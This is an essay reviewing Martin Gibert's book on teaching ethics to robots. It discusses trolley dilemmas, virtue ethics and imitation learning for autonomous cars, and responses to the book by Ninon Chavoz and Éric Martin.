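In *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, Ladd (2021) argues that Philippa Foot's original trolley case isn't strictly a moral dilemma and that she never meant it to be one. Ladd criticises experimental philosophers and the general media for neglecting the real philosophical questions behind the case, about the consistency of our moral judgments, the possibility of moral knowledge and the analysis of action. The article is not a review of Gibert's book.

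In the strict sense, a dilemma is a situation in which every option is wrong. In Foot's case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five people and kill one person on another track. Foot thought it was clear that he should steer, and she wanted to know why this is acceptable when it would be wrong for a judge to have an innocent man executed to save five people from a riot. She used the case to test principles, not to ask people what the driver should do.

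Gibert's case is closer to a real dilemma, since one person dies either way, and a real dilemma may have no right answer. Hicks argues in *Virtue Ethics for Robots* (2014) that no action is ethically correct when a child runs into the road and the car must either hit the child or endanger its passenger by swerving into parked cars, because each option is in some respect seriously bad, wrong or vicious. On this view, the exemplars' disagreement might be a sign that no answer is right. A lottery would then be a way to choose without claiming that the choice is right. This may be the best argument for Gibert's method, though he doesn't make it himself.

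David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for the self-driving car company Waymo, calls the dilemma a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He argues that an autonomous car should in theory always be able to prevent an accident. That seems too optimistic, since a child can step out from behind a van too close for any car to stop in time.

Pencolé's doubt is more serious. In a thought experiment the outcome of each choice is certain, but on a real road the pedestrian may step back or the lorry may brake, so the car has to compare risks. It might face a 30% chance of hitting the child on one side and a 60% chance of hitting the old man on the other. The exemplars' answers about certain deaths don't cover that choice. Gibert's designers could ask the exemplars about risks too, but the number of possible questions would grow very quickly.

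### Does a robot have to be virtuous?

The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp deny that AI systems can be virtuous, but accept that a robot may behave virtuously. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person does the right thing with the right feelings and for the right reasons, from a settled character. Constantinescu and Crisp imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A person, a robot or a stone rolling down a hillside might push the child to safety, but only the person can act out of courage or kindness.

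*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* applies their argument to self-driving cars. A car might behave like a virtuous driver, but we couldn't tell from its behaviour why it acted that way.

Gibert can agree with nearly all of this. He says that the robot only imitates and doesn't need to feel pain to know that it mustn't cause any. The exemplars have emotions that help them make wiser decisions, and the robot can benefit from those decisions if it has the right data. "Virtuous robot" is a slightly misleading name for a robot that copies virtuous people, but changing the name wouldn't affect the proposal.

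Imitation faces a harder problem if behaving well itself requires feelings and judgment. Mendieta and Wagner (2024), in *The Aristotelian Robot*, agree with Gibert that virtue ethics is the most promising approach for robots, but they hold that morality involves feeling before reason. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, focus on *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to see what a particular situation requires. They argue that practical wisdom is neither following rules nor generalising from cases. Supervised learning generalises from cases, so on their view it can't produce practical wisdom.

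This could matter in Mabaso's classroom. Suppose that most pupils in the recordings disrupt lessons because they are bored, and that the best teachers respond with a joke. One morning a girl shouts at the robot because her father has just gone into hospital. A good teacher might notice that something is wrong and speak to her quietly, even without having met such a case before. The robot may make a joke. More varied recordings would help, and human teachers make this mistake too, so the example doesn't show that imitation fails in general. Gibert would settle for robots that behave better than people ordinarily do, which doesn't require perfect judgment. But the robot is least reliable in unusual situations, which are often where we most need a virtuous person.

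### A combination of theories

Gibert kept working on the subject after the book. He took part in Lethica's autumn school on the ethical and aesthetic challenges of AI, according to its *Article on Martin Gibert* (2022), which also links to a University of Strasbourg article about virtuous robots and the choice between a child and an old man.

By 2021, however, Gibert no longer presented virtue ethics as a complete solution. He concludes his article by saying that nothing yet shows which of the three approaches will prevail, and that a subtle combination of them will probably be necessary. This seems right, because the virtuous robot already depends heavily on the other theories. Its designers need a rule about fair treatment to find hidden bias in the recordings, and they need to think about consequences when the car compares risks.

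Anthropic's guidance for its AI model Claude also combines character with rules. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) reads this guidance as a form of virtue ethics because it relies on dispositions rather than a simple set of rules. The post adds that human virtue ethics, unlike Anthropic's guidance, usually recommends virtue partly because it helps the virtuous person flourish. Gibert's proposal differs mainly in that his robot learns by copying the conduct or answers of chosen people, and nobody has to tell it why they are right. Anthropic wrote down its reasons and uses the document in training, so people outside the company can read and dispute them.

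## How was the book received in Quebec and France?

Few responses to the book are accessible, though newspapers and radio programmes may well have discussed it too. The fullest is a friendly review from Strasbourg. The harshest comes from Quebec, where Éric Martin attacked the whole field of AI ethics and cited Gibert's book in one footnote. The publishers' descriptions are advertising, and the Université de Montréal news notice came from Gibert's employer, so neither is good evidence of what readers thought.

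### A review and a lecture in Strasbourg

Ninon Chavoz reviewed the book for Lethica (2021), a University of Strasbourg institute for literature, ethics and the arts, in its October newsletter for members. The newsletter began a series of researcher profiles with Gibert and included short reviews of all three of his books. Lethica also lists the review in its online dictionary. Chavoz introduces the book to readers who mostly study literature, and she doesn't dispute any of its arguments. Her only complaint, in a postscript, is that some of the Flammarion copies on sale were defective, so she advises readers to buy the Quebec edition.

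Chavoz's summary describes parts of the book that the publishers' copy leaves out. Gibert starts from Foot's trolley case and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. He also draws on the science fiction of Isaac Asimov and Ursula Le Guin. A central chapter is about Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Chavoz cites its figure of a 50% chance that a machine with intelligence comparable to a human's will exist by 2050.

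She also credits the book with linking rules to expert systems and well-being to reinforcement learning. For virtue ethics, she mentions learning by imitation but does not name supervised learning. So Gibert seems to have worked out most of his pairing of moral theories and AI techniques before he set it out in the 2021 article.

According to Chavoz, a robot with rules is the most exposed to bad programming. Her example is Bostrom's paperclip factory, a machine that endangers humanity by making as many paperclips as it can. But the danger comes from maximising a badly chosen goal, so the example seems to fit reinforcement learning better than a list of duties. Russell makes his machine uncertain about what people want partly to avoid this kind of disaster.

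Chavoz describes Gibert's own solution as a form of "indirect normativity". Programmers give the machine a way of finding the moral standard, which for Gibert means imitating virtuous people. With direct normativity, they write the standard into the machine themselves, as a rule or a goal. Chavoz reports that the indirect approach is more flexible and technically easier, though somebody still has to choose the people to imitate.

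The moral exemplars Gibert names include Jesus, Gandhi, Confucius and Greta Thunberg. He wouldn't look first among ethics professors, or among the cleverest or richest people. His examples help to explain what an exemplar is, but they would be awkward to use as training data, because we can't ask Confucius what a self-driving car should do, and much of what we know about Jesus comes from his followers.

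Chavoz suggests considering fictional characters, such as Jean Valjean, Prince Andrei from *War and Peace* or Luke Skywalker. The idea has some merit. In *Les Misérables*, Valjean is living safely under a false name when a court is about to convict another man in his place. He gives himself up, and Victor Hugo spends a whole chapter on his reasons, which a video recording of the courtroom wouldn't show. But Valjean also steals silver from the bishop who took him in, so someone would have to choose which of his actions the robot should imitate. One novel also contains very few decisions compared with the thousands of examples that supervised learning usually needs.

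A year later, Gibert opened the institute's autumn school on AI with a two-hour lecture on 28 September 2022, according to the programme (Lethica, 2022). The other speakers included the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and the art collective Obvious, with readings from novels between the talks. Lethica (2022) later reported in its newsletter that 85 students and researchers attended the school.

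The article on virtuous robots that accompanied the visit appeared in the university's magazine, Savoir(s). The newsletter credits it to Gibert, while the announcement on Lethica's website describes it as an article about him. Either way, it is publicity for a guest of the university, not an independent judgment of the book. The Strasbourg material shows that literary scholars found the book useful, but they had also invited Gibert.

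### Éric Martin's attack on AI ethics

Éric Martin, who teaches at the Cégep Saint-Jean-sur-Richelieu, a college near Montreal, has no such sympathy for the subject. His article *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (2021), published in the journal Cahiers Société, repeats most of a lecture he gave with Maxime Ouellet in November 2019, about six months before Gibert's book came out. The book therefore can't have prompted the argument, and Martin added the reference to it later.

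The title alludes to *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), in which Karl Marx accused the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon of criticising capitalism without threatening its foundations. Martin makes a similar accusation against AI ethicists. He argues that companies and governments decide to develop AI, and ethicists then supply principles about privacy or discrimination that reassure the public but don't slow the development.

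Most of Martin's evidence concerns people other than Gibert. In 2017 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure wrote in Le Devoir that fears of AI ending humanity were excessive, relying on Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau of Mila, the Montreal AI institute, who were developing the technology. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who launched the Montreal Declaration, worked closely with Bengio and then joined Mila as an associate member. Montréal International, which promotes the city to investors, used its concern for ethics as a selling point. Martin also contrasts the Declaration's promise of a fair society with the oil company Suncor's plan to cut about five hundred truck drivers' jobs as it bought driverless trucks.

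To explain what he thinks these ethicists are missing, Martin uses a classification from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. It sorts theories of technology by their positions on whether technology is neutral and whether people can control it.

| | Technology develops on its own | People can control technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| Technology carries values | Substantialism | Critical theory |

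An instrumentalist wants to know how to make self-driving cars safe, and a determinist expects them to arrive whatever anyone does. A substantialist such as Martin Heidegger would see them as one more step in reducing life to calculation. A critical theorist would ask who profits from them, and why a society is developing private cars instead of better buses.

Martin classes liberal ethicists as instrumentalists and himself mostly as a critical theorist. He also accuses the ethicists of treating AI as inevitable, which is the determinist's mistake in this table. He could answer that the ethicists believe in controlling how people use AI but not whether anyone develops it.

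Martin mentions Gibert while discussing Cornelius Castoriadis, the Greek-French philosopher, who thought that ethics had become fashionable because people had given up on politics. For Castoriadis, trying to live well in a badly built house leads at best to unsatisfactory repairs, so we should ask what kind of institutions we want before we ask how to behave within them. Martin applies this to AI, writing that the only questions now allowed are about how to program robots not to be sexist or racist, and never about whether robots are desirable. In a footnote to this sentence, he refers the reader to *Faire la morale aux robots*, but he doesn't quote the book or discuss its arguments.

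Martin then turns to Michel Freitag, a Quebec sociologist who described three ways societies regulate what people do. Drivers in a village might slow down near the school because everyone knows they should. A modern state might set a speed limit after a public debate. Under what Freitag calls the "decisional-operational" mode, a computer system might collect traffic data and adjust every car's speed, with no debate about what the roads are for. (The driving example isn't Freitag's.) Once such systems are in place, Martin argues, moral values only come back afterwards, through committees of experts who discuss isolated problems. His example is the Moral Machine survey, in which such experts collect opinions instead of questioning the technology's development.

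Martin mentions Gibert in one other footnote, as one of the Quebec ethicists who met in April 2020 to advise Bengio and his colleagues at Mila on their COVID-19 tracing app. The group also included Maclure, the law professor Daniel Weinstock and Christine Tappolet, the director of the CRÉ. Martin doesn't say what Gibert advised.

### How far the criticism applies to Gibert

Martin says that AI ethicists are mostly followers of Kant or John Rawls, or utilitarians who endlessly replay the trolley problem. This fits Gibert only in part, since he uses a trolley-type dilemma but prefers virtue ethics. Martin's complaint that a catalogue of mechanical rules can't replace practical wisdom is close to Gibert's own reason for doubting automated deontology. The footnote makes the book sound narrower than it is, because bias is only one of Gibert's concerns.

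Martin is right that the book doesn't ask whether we should have these machines. Chavoz, who doesn't disagree with Gibert, confirms this and says he leaves that question to the ethics of AI. That doesn't mean he thinks the question is unimportant. On the IVADO page, Gibert mentions an environmental argument against self-driving cars, which is the sort of objection that Martin says ethicists never raise.

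Asking how to program a machine does not commit anyone to building it. Someone can oppose a war and still want rules for the treatment of prisoners. But public attention is limited, and a vivid puzzle about a child and an old man may distract people from asking whether they want self-driving cars.

Gibert's work on animals gives a good comparison. Campaigners against eating meat have to decide whether to support less painful methods of slaughter, which would spare some animals pain but might also make customers feel better about buying meat. Chavoz writes in the same newsletter that Gibert argues for veganism in *Voir son steak comme un animal mort* and attacks the ideology that makes eating animal products seem normal, natural and necessary. So when Gibert writes about meat, he asks the kind of question Martin wants philosophers to ask about robots.

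The cases differ, since every steak requires a dead animal, whereas a self-driving car might save lives. But the comparison suggests that Gibert could have questioned the robots too, and chose a different subject. That choice is reasonable in a short introduction to the ethics of algorithms, but a few pages on the case for doing without some of these machines would have been fairer to general readers, who may not read a second book on AI.

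Whether ethics makes the public accept AI is an empirical question, and Martin's evidence on it is mixed. The statements from Montréal International show that ethics helped to advertise the city, but not that it led people to accept a product they would otherwise have refused. The evidence from the tracing app is also mixed. Weinstock had publicly praised Mila's choices on privacy, but the Canadian government turned the app down because, as Martin reports, Mila wanted to collect location data and a lot of health and demographic data. The ethicists' involvement therefore wasn't enough to get the app accepted. But it was the government that stopped it, over privacy, which Weinstock had been reassuring about. Maclure later became more critical of Mila, which suggests that working with developers doesn't always silence an ethicist.

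Martin's worry about independence is harder to dismiss. He objects that the same university both develops AI and produces the ethics for it. Gibert was IVADO's ethics adviser, and a data science institute is unlikely to pay someone to argue that it should stop its work. This doesn't make Gibert's arguments wrong, and readers can check them for themselves, but it may affect which questions ethicists are paid to study.

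Martin's alternative is very general. He wants a new hierarchy of values, new political institutions, and limits on the power of the economy and technology. But he doesn't want to abolish technology, and says a different society could have a healthier relationship with it. Such a society would presumably keep some automatic machines, perhaps a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, and its citizens would still have to decide when the robot should insist. Gibert's question would therefore remain after the political change Martin hopes for, as it does despite the objections of those who would rather leave moral decisions to humans.

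It isn't clear whether Gibert thinks some robots should never be built. Chavoz's review lists military robots and sex robots among Gibert's examples but mentions no machine Gibert would ban, though a short review could easily have left one out. Gibert's method could help answer the question. If designers ask virtuous people when a military robot should fire on someone, and most answer that no robot should ever make that decision, the designers have learned something about whether to build it. But this works only if people can reject the question. A survey that only let them choose between targets, as the Moral Machine only lets them choose between victims, would never record that answer.
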